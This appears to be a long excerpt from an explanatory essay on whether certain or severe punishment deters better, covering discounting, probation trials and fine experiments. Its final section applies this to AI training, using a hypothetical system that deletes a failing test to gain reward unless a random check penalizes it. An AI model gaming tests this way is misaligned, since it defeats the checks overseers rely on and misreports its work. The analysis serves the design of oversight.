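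Becker would have read that pattern as a taste for risk, but impatience alone can produce it. Someone with δ = 0.9 would prefer a coin toss between 5 and 15 years to 10 years for certain, because the toss has an average weight of 6.0 and the certain sentence a weight of 6.5. The toss is equally likely to spare him years 6 to 10, which together have a weight of 2.4, or to add years 11 to 15, which have a weight of only 1.4. Polinsky and Shavell therefore call such a person a risk preferrer in imprisonment. Courts would deter him more by giving everyone the average sentence than by letting sentences vary from judge to judge.

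Fines can help test whether impatience explains why people respond more to the probability of a penalty than to its severity. Discounting shrinks a single payment of $2,000 by the same proportion as one of $1,000, so doubling a fine deters an impatient but otherwise risk-neutral person as much as doubling its probability. Impatience can't explain why the prisoners in Block and Gerety's auctions responded more to the probability of a fine, since the draw took place during the session.

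### When long sentences cost more than they save

If offenders discount future years in prison more than the state discounts the cost of providing them, replacing police with longer sentences may raise total spending. Polinsky and Shavell give an example in which offenders discount at 40 per cent a year, the state discounts at 5 per cent, and a year in prison costs $30,000. The state raises the sentence from 4 years to 5 and lowers p just enough to keep deterrence constant. p can fall from 30 to only 27.3 per cent, whereas it could fall to 24 per cent if offenders didn't discount. The expected prison bill per violation therefore rises from $33,509 to $37,177. The longer sentence is worthwhile only if the cut in policing saves more than $3,668 per violation.

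When Polinsky and Shavell reverse the two discount rates, the cost of imprisonment falls from $23,300 to $21,002. They prove that the longest possible sentence is best whenever offenders discount the future no more than the state. When offenders discount it more, a shorter sentence may be better. In one example, offenders discount at 20 per cent, the state discounts at 5 per cent, and the maximum sentence is 30 years. The best policy is then a 10-year sentence with a 4 per cent chance of punishment.

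A similar result follows if the first year in prison is much worse than later years, perhaps because of humiliation or the loss of a career. Polinsky and Shavell think this is likely for white-collar offenders, and suggest that moderate sentences imposed with a fairly high probability may work best for them.

### How impatient are offenders?

When a Florida teenager turns 18, the courts start to treat him as an adult, and his expected time in custody after an arrest rises by about 230 per cent. Lee and McCrary (2009), in *The Deterrence Effect of Prison*, used this change as a natural test. They followed 64,073 people whom the Florida police had arrested before the age of 17. Exact dates in the records let them compare the weeks just before and after these people's 18th birthdays, when little besides the penalty should have changed.

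The odds of being arrested for a serious crime fell by about 1.8 per cent at 18, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero. The data rule out a fall of 11 per cent or more. Adults were nonetheless treated more harshly. About 20 per cent of those arrested just before turning 18 were arrested again within 30 days, compared with about 10 per cent of those arrested just after, probably because more of the adults were still locked up.

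Lee and McCrary built a version of Becker's model to judge how small this response was. In their model, people decide each day whether to offend. With a yearly discount factor of 0.95, it predicts a fall of about 94 per cent in the odds of arrest. Even with a factor of 0.01, it predicts a fall of about 79 per cent. The predicted fall would drop to 11 per cent only if people valued tomorrow at just 71 per cent of today.

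Those predictions depend on an assumed distribution of gains from crime. If few teenagers are close to indifferent about offending, even a large change in the penalty will alter few decisions. Lee and McCrary therefore repeated the exercise assuming only that more valuable criminal opportunities are rarer. Under this assumption, their best estimate rules out yearly discount factors above 0.022, although statistical uncertainty allows higher values. At 0.022, a life sentence would weigh about as much as three months in prison served immediately. They also conclude that a 10 per cent increase in sentences would reduce offending in this group by at most 1.3 per cent.

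Extreme impatience is hard to distinguish from ignorance here. A teenager who doesn't know how much the penalty rises at the age of majority has no reason to change his behaviour when he reaches it. Lee and McCrary argue that people with an arrest record are more likely to know, but concede that potential offenders may greatly underestimate punishments. Randi Hjalmarsson found that young people in American survey data perceived a smaller change at the age of majority than actually occurred.

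Lovett (2018), in *Do Greater Sanctions Deter Youth Crime?*, used Californian records and found a larger drop at 18, with violent crime falling by 10 to 12 per cent. Yet his estimates imply that making penalties 10 per cent harsher reduces crime by only 1.5 to 1.7 per cent, close to Lee and McCrary's upper limit.

A mass pardon in Italy allows a more direct estimate of the discount factor. In 2006, the government released more than 20,000 prisoners, over a third of the prison population, on the condition that anyone convicted again would serve their remaining time on top of the new sentence. Two people with the same original sentence could have different amounts of time left because they had entered prison on different dates. *Criminal Discount Factors and Deterrence* (Mastrobuoni and Rivers, 2016) uses these differences to measure how the deterrent effect of an extra month in prison depends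 on the length of the sentence it is added to.

About 22 per cent of those released were back in prison within 17 months. Among people whose original sentence was under a year, each additional month they would have to serve if they reoffended lowered that share by 1.46 percentage points. The reduction was 0.50 points for original sentences of one to two years and almost zero for those above six years. Discounting predicts this pattern if people's next sentence would be about as long as their original one, because those facing long sentences would serve the extra month far in the future. The pattern could also arise if people who commit serious crimes are harder to deter.

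Mastrobuoni and Rivers estimate an average yearly discount factor of 0.74, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 0.83. At that rate, doubling a 5-year sentence adds 22 per cent to its weight for the offender, and doubling a 10-year sentence adds only 5 per cent. The factor varies widely between groups. It is 0.70 for drug offenders, 0.92 for people convicted of organizing prostitution, which resembles running a business, and 0.99 for the small group with an academic secondary education or more.

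These former prisoners seem far more patient than Florida's teenagers. They were 38 years old on average, and the condition of their release gave them good reason to know the penalty for another conviction.

The Italian discount factor of 0.74 also helps to explain why very different penalties can have similar effects. The pardon raised expected sentences by 37 per cent. California's three-strikes law, which imposes at least 20 years for a third conviction, raised them by 313 per cent. Each reduced reoffending by about 17 per cent. When sentences are discounted by this factor, the increases shrink to 18 per cent for the pardon and 24 per cent for three strikes.

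How this affects Becker's trade depends on the gain from the crime. Suppose the gain just offsets half a year in prison served immediately. The next table gives the sentence needed to deter a person who is otherwise risk neutral.

| Probability of punishment p | No discounting | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 0.2 | 2.5 years | 2.7 years | 3.5 years |
| 0.15 | 3.3 years | 3.8 years | 6.7 years |
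| 0.1 | 5 years | 6.6 years | none |
| 0.06 | 8.3 years | 17 years | none |
| 0.02 | 25 years | none | none |

At a discount factor of δ = 0.74, no sentence deters if the probability of punishment, p, is 0.13 or lower, and 0.13 is close to the arrest rate for burglary. At δ = 0.9, the limit is 0.05. If the gain from the crime is smaller, both limits are proportionally lower.

### Impatience or present bias?

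The Italian data identify the discount factor, δ, but not present bias, β. Mastrobuoni and Rivers infer δ from how quickly the effect of an extra month fades as the sentence gets longer. Present bias doesn't change that rate, because β reduces the weight a person gives to every future month by the same proportion. A person with β = 0.5 therefore behaves like a person with β = 1 who finds prison half as bad.

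A hyperbolic discount function, 1/(1 + kt), in which impatience is strong at first and then weakens gradually, fitted the data worse than steady discounting. But the estimate of k was so imprecise that it was consistent with anything from no discounting to a weight of 0.24 for events a year away, and few of the prisoners faced very short sentences, where the two kinds of discounting differ most.

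Lee and McCrary leave the same possibility open. A low β would reduce the weight teenagers give to the juvenile penalty, the adult penalty and the gap between them, so it could help explain why offending changed so little at 18. An estimate of δ that assumes β = 1 might then make the teenagers look more impatient about distant years than they are.

Mastrobuoni and Rivers suggest that the source of the decline may not matter to a policy-maker who only wants to know how strongly longer sentences deter. It does matter when considering what else might work, because a person with present bias can break rules he intends to keep. Suppose that a violation gains him $100 and leads to an expected penalty of $150 a month later, with β = 0.5 and almost no steady discounting. When he considers the violation a week ahead, β halves both amounts, so he plans to obey. When the moment comes, the $100 counts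 in full but the penalty counts as only $75, so he violates. A steady discounter would rank the two amounts the same way at both times.

Researchers could distinguish present bias from steady impatience by imposing the same fine at once, after a week or after two weeks. If people are present-biased, the first week of delay should make the fine a much weaker deterrent, and the second week should hardly weaken it further. If they are steadily impatient, each week should weaken it by the same proportion.

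The distinction also affects how much an authority gains from faster courts. For someone with β = 0.5 and a yearly δ of 0.9, cutting the delay from six months to three days makes a penalty weigh only about 5 per cent more, because present bias halves the penalty's weight at either delay. For someone with no present bias and the extreme discount factor of 0.022 from Florida, the same change makes it weigh about six and a half times as much.

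### Swift and certain punishment

If the distant years of a long sentence deter so little, an enforcer might do better with short punishments that come quickly and almost every time. Cost is an obstacle, but Mark Kleiman and Beau Kilmer showed in a 2009 model that an enforcer with limited resources may be able to make punishment certain without punishing more people.

The probability of punishment, p, depends on how many other people violate. Suppose that obeying a rule costs each of two people $10, the penalty is $15, and the enforcer can punish only one person in each round. If both violate, each expects to pay $7.50, which is less than the $10 cost of obeying. But if one obeys, the other is certain to be punished for violating, and so obeys too. The same two people under the same enforcer can therefore settle into both obeying or both violating.

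The enforcer can get both to comply by announcing which of them it will punish if both violate. That person would face a certain penalty of $15 for violating, and so obeys. The enforcer can then give the other its full attention, so the other obeys too and the enforcer punishes nobody. A temporary increase in capacity can have the same lasting effect, since the enforcer no longer needs the extra capacity once violations have fallen.

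Severity could also achieve this with patient, risk-neutral people. With two people, any penalty above $20 would be enough, but with 100 people and one punishment per round, the penalty would have to exceed $1,000. A priority list of any length works with any penalty above $10, but the enforcer must notice every violation, and everyone must trust that those higher on the list will obey. If the person at the top keeps violating, perhaps because of an addiction, he uses up the enforcer's capacity in every round and everyone below him can violate safely. Kleiman and Kilmer suggest concentrating on a small group and adding people as its violations fall.

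Judge Steven Alm started Hawaii's HOPE programme for people on probation in 2004, and it grew from 35 participants to about 1,500 in four years. *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (Hawken and Kleiman, 2009) describes how it differed from ordinary probation. Ordinary probationers took a scheduled drug test about once a month, and violations often went unpunished until a judge sent the offender to prison for months or years. HOPE participants took about six random tests a month. Every detected violation led to a hearing, usually within 72 hours, and typically to a few days in jail.

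Bulman, in *Hawaii HOPE*, reports the results of a one-year randomized trial.

| Outcome over one year | HOPE | Ordinary probation |
|---|---|---|
| Positive drug tests | 13% | 46% |
| Missed appointments | 9% | 23% |
| Arrested for a new offence | 21% | 47% |
| Probation revoked | 7% | 15% |
| Days of incarceration imposed | 138 | 267 |

An earlier pilot comes closer to Becker's trade between the probability and severity of punishment. Participants spent about as many days in jail for probation violations as a comparison group, but served them in shorter, more frequent terms, and the police arrested them less than half as often. Judges at first imposed terms of different lengths, and Hawken and Kleiman found that longer terms didn't improve compliance.

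These results fit impatience and present bias equally well, particularly because officers arrested participants on the spot after a failed morning test. They would also fit patient people who learn from experience, because frequent sanctions give them more penalties to learn from. HOPE changed the speed, certainty and size of punishment at the same time. It also gave participants a warning from the judge and sent those who kept failing to intensive drug treatment.

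By 2015, similar programmes had started in 28 American states, according to the NIJ, the Justice Department's research agency. A larger trial then tested whether the Hawaiian results would hold elsewhere, randomly assigning more than 1,500 probationers at four sites to HOPE or ordinary probation. *Outcome Findings from the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* (2016) reports that arrests were largely similar in the two groups, and that at two of the sites more HOPE participants had their probation revoked. It concludes that HOPE is unlikely to bring better outcomes and lower costs for broad classes of moderate- to high-risk probationers. In *Economic Evaluation of the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment*, Cowell, Barnosky and colleagues followed 625 of the participants for two years and found that HOPE cost the criminal justice system more than ordinary probation. In Hawaii, by contrast, Hawken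 and Kleiman had estimated that HOPE saved over $6,000 a year per participant by reducing incarceration, for an extra cost of about $1,400.

Hawken and Kleiman had warned that another jurisdiction might not match Hawaii's coordination between courts, police and probation officers, or its unusually well-trained staff. But it is hard to blame poor execution for the four-site trial's disappointing results, because its evaluators rated implementation as very good to excellent. Other replications did better. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance's summary of a review by James Oleson describes the results as mixed, with significant benefits at some sites.

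Arrests for new crimes test swift punishment only indirectly, because HOPE's short jail terms applied to failed drug tests and missed appointments. A participant could respond by staying off drugs and keeping appointments while still committing burglaries, for which the delay and chance of punishment had hardly changed. Revocations are also ambiguous, because a programme that tests people six times as often will detect more violations even if behaviour stays the same. Where judges respond to repeated failures by revoking probation, more people may go to prison as a result.

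## What do experiments and field data show about certainty against severity?

When people in laboratory experiments know the odds, a larger fine usually deters them at least as well as a proportionally higher chance of punishment. Studies of real crime usually find that certainty deters more than severity. The two kinds of study mostly examine different penalties at different probabilities, and their findings conflict less when the penalties and probabilities are similar. People's discounting of the future can explain why longer prison sentences deter little additional crime, and learning from experience can explain why rare fines fail to deter repeated violations. Hardly any of the evidence concerns penalties as rare and severe as those Becker's result implies are best.

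### Experiments with stated odds

Wieclawski's master's thesis, *Severity versus Probability of Punishment* (2024), surveys the field and counts fewer than two dozen experiments comparing certainty with severity outside tax evasion. Most favour severity, including four in which participants could steal from one another. Tax experiments tend to favour certainty. A 2010 meta-study by Calvin Blackwell found that more frequent audits improved compliance, while larger fines had mixed effects. In Wieclawski's own experiment, participants could take money from a charity. The results depended on whether he described the outcomes as gains or losses and on whether the chance of being caught was small or large.

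A fair comparison raises p and F by the same proportion, or trades one for the other so that pF stays constant. *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* (Friesen, 2009 working paper, published as an article in 2012) reports an experiment of this kind with 139 students at the University of Queensland. Each student decided 30 times whether to obey a regulation. Obeying cost 4 to 14 Australian dollars, so a violator gained that amount, b. Violators risked a fine of $4 to $20, and the students knew the fine and the chance of an inspection. One randomly chosen decision counted towards their pay.

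Friesen concludes that severity deters more than certainty. When the expected fine (pF) was below the cost of complying, raising the chance of inspection by 10 percentage points while cutting the fine to keep pF constant lowered compliance by about 8 points. This fits risk aversion. In a separate lottery test, 83 per cent of the students were risk averse and 4 per cent were risk seeking, and the more risk-averse students complied more often.

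The detailed results are less favourable to rare, severe penalties. The table gives the share of students who obeyed when doing so cost $5.

| Expected fine | Fine of $20 | Fine of $10 | Smaller fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 21% (p = 0.1) | 19% (p = 0.2) | – |
| $4 | 33% (p = 0.2) | 49% (p = 0.4) | 17% ($6.67, p = 0.6) and 17% ($5, p = 0.8) |
| $6 | 79% (p = 0.3) | 81% (p = 0.6) | 68% ($7.50, p = 0.8) |

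Doubling the fine from $10 to $20 and halving the chance of inspection made no real difference in two of the three rows, but cut compliance from 49 to 33 per cent in the middle row. This effect was weaker, but still present, among the 90 students who made no obvious mistakes elsewhere in the experiment.

Severity deterred better than certainty where the alternative was a very small fine. Friesen made ten comparisons in which the expected fine was below the cost of obeying. In six of them, compliance fell significantly when a higher chance of inspection replaced a larger fine. The smaller fine in all six was within $2 of the cost of obeying. A student who saves $5 by violating and then pays a fine of $6.67 is only $1.67 worse off than if he had obeyed, so even frequent inspections deter him little. If the fine is $5, he cannot end up worse off. In all six comparisons, the chance of inspection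 was also at least 0.4 before it was raised. Becker's trade, by contrast, involves fines many times larger than the gain, at much lower probabilities.

Risk aversion about total wealth is too weak to explain why a third of the students obeyed. For someone with $1,000 and logarithmic utility, a 20 per cent chance of a $20 fine is as bad as losing $4.03 for certain, so that person would risk the fine rather than pay $5 to obey. The students who paid probably judged the fine by itself rather than as a small part of their wealth.

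Overweighting, which could also make them cautious, fits the top row badly. With the weights used earlier (Prelec's formula at α = 0.5 in rank-dependent utility), a 10 per cent chance of losing $20 feels as bad as losing $5.54 for certain, and a 20 per cent chance of losing $10 feels as bad as losing $3.76. People who weight probabilities this way should pay $5 to avoid the first risk but not the second, but about a fifth of the students paid in each case.

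In other experiments, severity mattered more than certainty or the two mattered equally. Friesen describes one by Lisa Anderson and Sarah Stafford (2003), in which members of a group could contribute to a shared fund or keep their money and risk a penalty. Their contributions responded more to the size of the penalty than to its probability. Engel and Nagin's risk-averse participants also responded more to severity. James Murphy and John Stranlund (2007) simulated a market in emissions permits and found that compliance was the same under a low and a high probability of detection when the expected penalty was the same.

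In *A Random Shock Is Not Random Assignment*, Engel (2016) found no initial difference either. His 144 participants could take up to 20 tokens from someone else. One group faced a 50 per cent chance of a check, and anyone caught lost the stolen tokens plus one more for each one stolen. The other group faced a 37.5 per cent chance, and anyone caught lost the stolen tokens plus 1.66 more for each. Stealing was a fair bet in both groups, and in the first round they stole equally often and took similar amounts.

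### Fines in the field

Traffic enforcement comes closest to these experiments, because the penalty is a fine and cameras count violations accurately. Bar-Ilan (2000), in *The Response to Large and Small Penalties in a Natural Experiment*, examined what happened when authorities changed either the chance of a ticket or the fine for running a red light.

Fairfax, Virginia, installed red-light cameras but kept its fine at $50. Relative to nearby cities, violations fell by about 50 per cent at intersections with cameras and by 34 per cent at other intersections in Fairfax. Violations probably fell at the other intersections because drivers didn't know exactly where the cameras were. California and Israel raised their fines, California from $104 to $271 and Israel from 400 to 1,000 shekels. Bar-Ilan estimates that a 1 per cent rise in the fine reduces violations by roughly 0.2 per cent, so the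 Californian increase would have reduced them by about 17 per cent.

The cameras had the larger effect, but they also changed the chance of a ticket by much more. Before Fairfax installed them, drivers received a ticket for about 1.1 per cent of violations. If drivers responded equally strongly to the chance of a ticket and to the fine, the chance would have to rise 32-fold, to about 35 per cent, for violations to halve. An increase of that size is plausible because a camera can catch most violations at its own intersection. The figures are therefore compatible with certainty and severity having equal effects.

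The response to higher fines is hard to explain with a simple model of learning from experience. Running a red light saves at most about a minute, which is worth 33 cents to someone who values time at $20 an hour. A driver who recalls ten past violations, one of which led to a fine, would stop if that fine exceeded $3.33. If he recalls no fines, the size of the fine makes no difference. Under this model, raising the fine from $104 to $271 should have had no effect, yet violations in Oxnard, California, fell immediately and remained lower, so some drivers must have responded to the fine they had heard about.

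*The Response of Criminals and Noncriminals to Fines*, by Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote (2004), finds that younger drivers and drivers of older cars responded more strongly to higher fines. The result for older cars fits risk aversion about wealth if their drivers have less money, because the same fine takes a larger share of what they own.

Oxnard had introduced its cameras about six months before the fine rose, and Israel had been using cameras for years. These cases suggest that higher fines work when drivers already take the risk of a ticket seriously. They provide little evidence on whether higher fines would work if drivers were checked less often.

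Earnhart and Friesen (2014), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, estimated the effects of certainty and severity on discharges from large American chemical plants from 1995 to 2001. They calculated the ratio of each plant's monthly discharge of suspended solids to its legal limit, and looked at how it changed after federal penalties against that plant, or against other plants in the same state, over the previous 12 months. They measured certainty by the number of penalties per month and severity by the average size of a penalty. When they used inspections to measure certainty instead, as earlier studies had, neither certainty nor severity had a detectable effect.

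When penalties were both frequent and large, increasing either their certainty or their severity reduced pollution, and certainty had the larger effect. But plants rarely faced such strong enforcement. The next table shows how often Earnhart and Friesen's estimates imply a statistically significant effect under the conditions plants faced.

| Change in enforcement | Less pollution | More pollution |
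|---|---|---|
| More frequent penalties against other plants | 10% of monthly observations | 70% |
| Larger penalties against other plants | 31% | 0% |
| More frequent penalties against the plant itself | 1% | 0% |
| Larger penalties against the plant itself | 0.4% | 98.6% |

In these figures, larger penalties against other plants reduced pollution more often than more frequent penalties did, so certainty was not generally more effective than severity. However, larger penalties against a plant itself seemed to increase its pollution almost everywhere.

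Earnhart and Friesen suggest that weak enforcement can displace a manager's own wish to obey the law. A manager may also believe that a regulator with a limited budget is less likely to act against his plant after penalizing others. Becker's model includes neither effect. The study is only partly about lawbreaking, because discharges averaged about a third of the legal limit. Many plants therefore had no violation to deter, and their pollution could rise while staying well within the limit.

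Studies of policy changes are also hard to interpret because people may respond to a change in enforcement differently from how they would respond to the same rules if they had always lived under them. After eight rounds of his experiment, Engel switched each group to the other group's rules. Participants who moved to the lower chance of a check began to steal more often, while those who moved to the higher chance stole somewhat less often. A researcher who saw only the switch would conclude that certainty deters more, although the two sets of rules had produced no difference in the first round. When Engel later restored the original rules, changes in the amounts stolen pointed towards severity as the stronger deterrent.

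### Police and prison

Research on more serious crime has a clearer pattern. Eide, Rubin and Shepherd (2006), in *Economics of Crime*, report that most statistical studies find that the probability of punishment deters crime and that its severity does so to a lesser degree. Wieclawski reaches a similar conclusion from later work, though he cites two studies in which severity had the larger effect. The National Academies' *Behavioral Economics* (2023) reports that lengthening already long prison sentences has little effect on crime, while carefully targeted policing can deter it.

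These studies more often compare the effects of police and prison than the separate effects of the probability of punishment (p) and its severity (F). Wieclawski, drawing on a 2013 review by Daniel Nagin, explains that researchers usually measure changes in certainty through police budgets, numbers or patrols, and changes in severity through longer sentences, higher fines or the death penalty. An extra patrol raises the chance of punishment, but it may also interrupt a burglary or make a house harder to enter. An impatient offender heavily discounts an extra year added to a ten-year sentence.

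The National Academies' review attributes the finding that police deter crime more than long sentences do to offenders' present bias, whereas Becker attributed it to their taste for risk. Steady discounting is a better explanation because, unlike present bias, it reduces the weight of a sentence's last years the most. If offenders discount steadily, longer sentences should add little deterrence, as Mastrobuoni and Rivers found in Italy. Steady discounting is also one explanation for the weak response that Lee and McCrary found among Florida's teenagers.

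Errors in measurement can also exaggerate the effect of certainty. Researchers often measure certainty as arrests divided by recorded crimes. Suppose victims report more offences, so recorded crime rises by 10 per cent while actual crime and arrests stay the same. Measured certainty then falls by about 9 per cent, and less certain punishment appears to have led to more crime.

Governments often change p and F for the same reasons, which makes the two effects hard to separate. If a city responds to a crime wave with more police and longer sentences, and crime then falls, either could be responsible. If it only lengthens sentences while crime is still rising, the longer sentences may appear to increase crime. Wieclawski cites a 2017 review in which Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary note that researchers struggle to isolate one policy change from another and that governments rarely make such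 changes at random. Studies like those of the Florida birthdays and the Italian pardon avoid much of this problem, but they measure only the response to longer sentences.

### Which explanations fit?

The next table shows whether each distortion, on its own, makes a rise in p or an equal percentage rise in F the stronger deterrent.

| Distortion | Fines | Prison |
|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion | Severity | Severity |
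| Risk seeking | Certainty | Certainty |
| Overweighting small probabilities | Severity | Severity |
| Neglect | Certainty, if p crosses the threshold | Certainty, if p crosses the threshold |
| Underweighting from experience | Certainty, mainly at low p | Certainty, mainly at low p |
| Steady discounting | Equal effects | Certainty |
| Present bias | Equal effects | Equal effects |

Risk seeking is a weak explanation for the difference between laboratory and field results. It requires offenders to differ sharply from students, as they did in Block and Gerety's auctions, but Friesen noted in 2009 that nobody had replicated that result. Most of Khadjavi's German inmates were not risk seeking, and drivers with criminal records responded to higher fines just as other drivers did. Bar-Ilan argues that people who run red lights must like risk, because the danger of an accident would deter anyone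 else. This argument assumes that these drivers know the danger and take it into account.

Learning from experience is a better supported explanation. Teodorescu and colleagues tested students and online workers with small fines, and found that frequent checks deterred them more than rare checks with larger fines. Neither a special taste for risk among criminals nor the discounting of prison can explain this result. Their participants learned the odds over many rounds, whereas Friesen told hers the odds and changed them from one decision to the next. In Teodorescu and colleagues' experiments, the advantage of frequent checks also disappeared when both policies used moderate probabilities, and Friesen found that severity deterred more than certainty only at probabilities of 0.4 or more. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. But drivers responded to higher fines for running red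 lights, so experience cannot be the only factor.

Risk aversion and overweighting both predict Friesen's overall result, and her lottery test cannot separate them. A student who overweights a small chance of a bad outcome will choose safe lotteries and obey regulations, just as a risk-averse student will. Neither explanation easily accounts for her results at low probabilities, where a larger fine should have increased compliance but did not. They also cannot explain why rare, large fines did worse in Teodorescu and colleagues' experiments. If participants in those experiments were risk averse or overweighted small chances, something else must have outweighed the effect.

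Research that the National Academies describe provides some direct evidence that people neglect small probabilities, since they ignored changes in the probability of arrest below a certain tipping point. That point moved with the probability from which people started, which counts against a fixed threshold like the one in al-Nowaihi and Dhami's composite theory. Red lights may be another example of neglect. In Fairfax, about 0.2 per cent of violations led to an accident and 1.1 per cent to a ticket, so drivers with a threshold between these figures would ignore the risk of an accident but worry about the fine. But drivers who have never had an accident may behave the same way because of that experience, and Bar-Ilan's data cannot distinguish the two explanations.

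Outside the laboratory, stigma and forfeiture could give certainty an advantage regardless of people's attitude to risk. Mungan and Klick argue that a higher probability of punishment makes an offender more likely to suffer these losses, while a longer sentence leaves them unchanged. Laboratory experiments largely remove this effect, because the fine was the violator's only loss in Friesen's experiment and Engel counted the forfeited tokens when he set his penalties. None of the field studies above measures how much of certainty's advantage comes from stigma and forfeiture.

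Cost has kept experimenters from testing the severe, rare penalties that matter most for Becker's result. A 1 per cent chance of Friesen's largest fine, $20, can offset a gain of only 20 cents, and few students will think carefully about so little money. To test the same probability with a gain of $5, a researcher would need a fine of at least $500 and participants who could pay it.

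## Which distortions are built into a training objective?

Of the distortions that affect people, the usual objective in reinforcement learning can contain only impatience, and only when the designer discounts later rewards. The objective is risk-neutral and uses true probabilities, so Becker's trade-off between checks and penalties holds exactly. Researchers have also tried adding risk aversion, risk seeking and prospect theory's probability weights to the objective. These points describe what a system would learn from unlimited experience, and training on a limited number of episodes can add other distortions.

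### The standard objective

In the earlier example, a system earns b by deleting a failing test and loses F if a random check finds the deletion, which happens with probability p. The standard objective counts only the average return, so the break-even penalty is b/p however small p becomes. Limited wealth doesn't cap the penalty either, as it does for a human offender, because a designer can write a penalty of any size into the reward.

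The training of language models usually adds a term to this objective. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, give the standard objective as the expected reward minus a charge for drifting away from a reference model, which is typically the model as it was before this stage. If c is the weight on that charge, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of deleting the test rather than fixing it by

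exp((b − pF)/c).

With b = 1 and c = 0.1, an expected penalty of 1 leaves the odds of deletion unchanged, and an expected penalty of 1.3 cuts them to a twentieth. The designer therefore needs a penalty somewhat larger than b/p to make deletion rare. But only the product pF matters, so a penalty of 13 at p = 0.1 has the same effect as a penalty of 1,300 at p = 0.001.

### Adding an attitude to risk

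One way to make a system care about risk is exponential utility, which replaces the expected return with

V = (1/λ) · ln E[exp(λR)],

where R is the return. Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, note that for small λ this is roughly the average return plus λ/2 times its variance. A negative λ makes the system risk averse, a positive λ makes it risk seeking, and as λ approaches zero the standard objective returns.

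Suppose that fixing the test gives a return of 0, while deleting it gives b, or b − F after a check. If λ = −a, setting V to zero for deletion gives the break-even penalty

F = (1/a) · ln[1 + (exp(ab) − 1)/p].

For a risk-seeking system with λ = a, a break-even penalty exists only if p is above 1 − exp(−ab). If p is lower, no penalty is large enough to deter the system.

Another common choice is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst share α of outcomes. If α is 0.05 and p is 0.001, checks catch 100 of every 100,000 episodes in which the system deletes the test. If F is the only source of bad outcomes, the worst 5,000 episodes include all 100. The penalty rate among those 5,000 is 2 per cent, so their average return is b − 0.02F. The penalty counts 20 times as much as in the standard objective, and the break-even penalty falls from 1,000b to 50b. In general, the break-even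 penalty is αb/p when p is below α. When p is α or more, all the worst episodes end in a penalty, and F = b is enough.

The table compares these objectives, with a = 0.1/b for exponential utility and α = 0.05 for CVaR.

| Probability of detection p | Standard objective | Exponential utility, risk averse | CVaR | Exponential utility, risk seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10b | 7.2b | b | 30b |
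| 0.01 | 100b | 24b | 5b | none |
| 0.001 | 1,000b | 47b | 50b | none |
| 0.0001 | 10,000b | 70b | 500b | none |

Under CVaR, once p is below α, a tenfold cut in checks still requires a tenfold rise in the penalty, as in Becker's trade, but the penalty is one twentieth of the usual size. Under risk-averse exponential utility, each further tenfold cut adds only about 23b to the required penalty. For the risk-seeking system, no penalty is large enough to deter when p is below 0.095, a floor much like the one for the person with squared utility.

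The twentyfold weight under CVaR disappears if other losses fill the worst 5 per cent of episodes. Suppose that 6 per cent of episodes end in a crash whatever the system does, and that a crash reduces the return by 100b. The worst 5 per cent are then all crashes, and a penalty of 50b has no effect. It would have to exceed about 100b to have any. Designers therefore need to know what other disasters can occur if they rely on CVaR, but not if they use the standard objective.

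### What risk-sensitive systems learned

Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, trained systems with an approximation to exponential utility. On a small grid, each system had 25 steps to reach a reward worth one point, and lost a point for every step it spent in water. On half the steps, wind pushed it in a random direction. With the risk parameter λ at zero, the system took a middle route and had the highest average return. The most risk-averse system took a long detour and sometimes failed to reach the reward, while the most risk-seeking one walked along the water's edge. The share of time spent in the water rose steadily as λ increased from risk-averse to risk-seeking values.

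In a separate experiment, systems chose repeatedly between a fixed reward and a random one. When the averages were equal, the system with λ = 0 should have been indifferent, but it slightly favoured the fixed reward. Delétang and colleagues believe noisy exploration during training caused this. If they are right, a system can acquire an attitude to risk that isn't part of its objective.

Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, produced risk attitudes on purpose by changing the training experience instead of the objective. For example, a system becomes risk seeking if another agent in its training environment anticipates its plans and helps them succeed. A designer who wants to know how a system will respond to risk therefore has to look at both the objective and the training experience.

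Risk aversion can also make good behaviour harder to learn. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) describes a maze that closely resembles Becker's problem. Reaching a target earned 16 points, and each step deducted one point, up to a total of 32. The short route crossed a zone where, in 20 per cent of episodes, a guard deducted a random amount that averaged 32 points. The guard's expected deduction was 6.4 points, and the short route had the better average return. CVaR at α = 0.05 counts only the worst 5 per cent of crossings, which are the quarter of guard encounters with the largest deductions. The average deduction in those encounters is about 76 points, which makes the long route clearly better under CVaR.

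A standard CVaR method failed to learn the long route. At each training step, the method ran 400 episodes and updated the policy on the worst 20. Up to half of the episodes took the long route, but none of those was ever among the worst 20. In most steps, the worst episodes reached neither the guard nor the target and all scored −32, so the method had no direction in which to change the policy. Greenberg and colleagues call this blindness to success. They prove that larger batches don't fix it, because the successful episodes remain outside the worst 5 per cent.

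To fix this, they started with α = 1, the standard objective, and lowered it gradually while running more episodes with an expensive guard. With only the gradual change, the system learned the short route, and with only the extra guards, it couldn't learn from its successful episodes. With both, it learned the long route. Running more episodes with a guard amounts to checking more often in training, and the method corrects for this by giving those episodes less weight. That option isn't available when real inspectors have to make the checks.

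A risk-sensitive system can also need an enormous amount of experience to learn. For exponential utility, Fei and colleagues prove that the experience needed grows exponentially with the size of λ and the length of the episode, whether the system is risk averse or risk seeking. So although a strongly risk-averse objective allows a smaller penalty to deter, it may require far more training.

### Risk-sensitive training of language models

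Researchers have since applied risk-sensitive objectives to language models. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) adds CVaR to RLHF, so that training concentrates on the model's worst responses. The motive, as Liu and colleagues explain, is that when training limits only the average harm, many very safe responses can offset a few seriously harmful ones. Under the standard objective, a designer could correct this by penalizing severe harm more heavily. That is difficult if the score is bounded, as with a toxicity classifier whose output lies between 0 and 1. CVaR then offers another way to give rare harm more weight.

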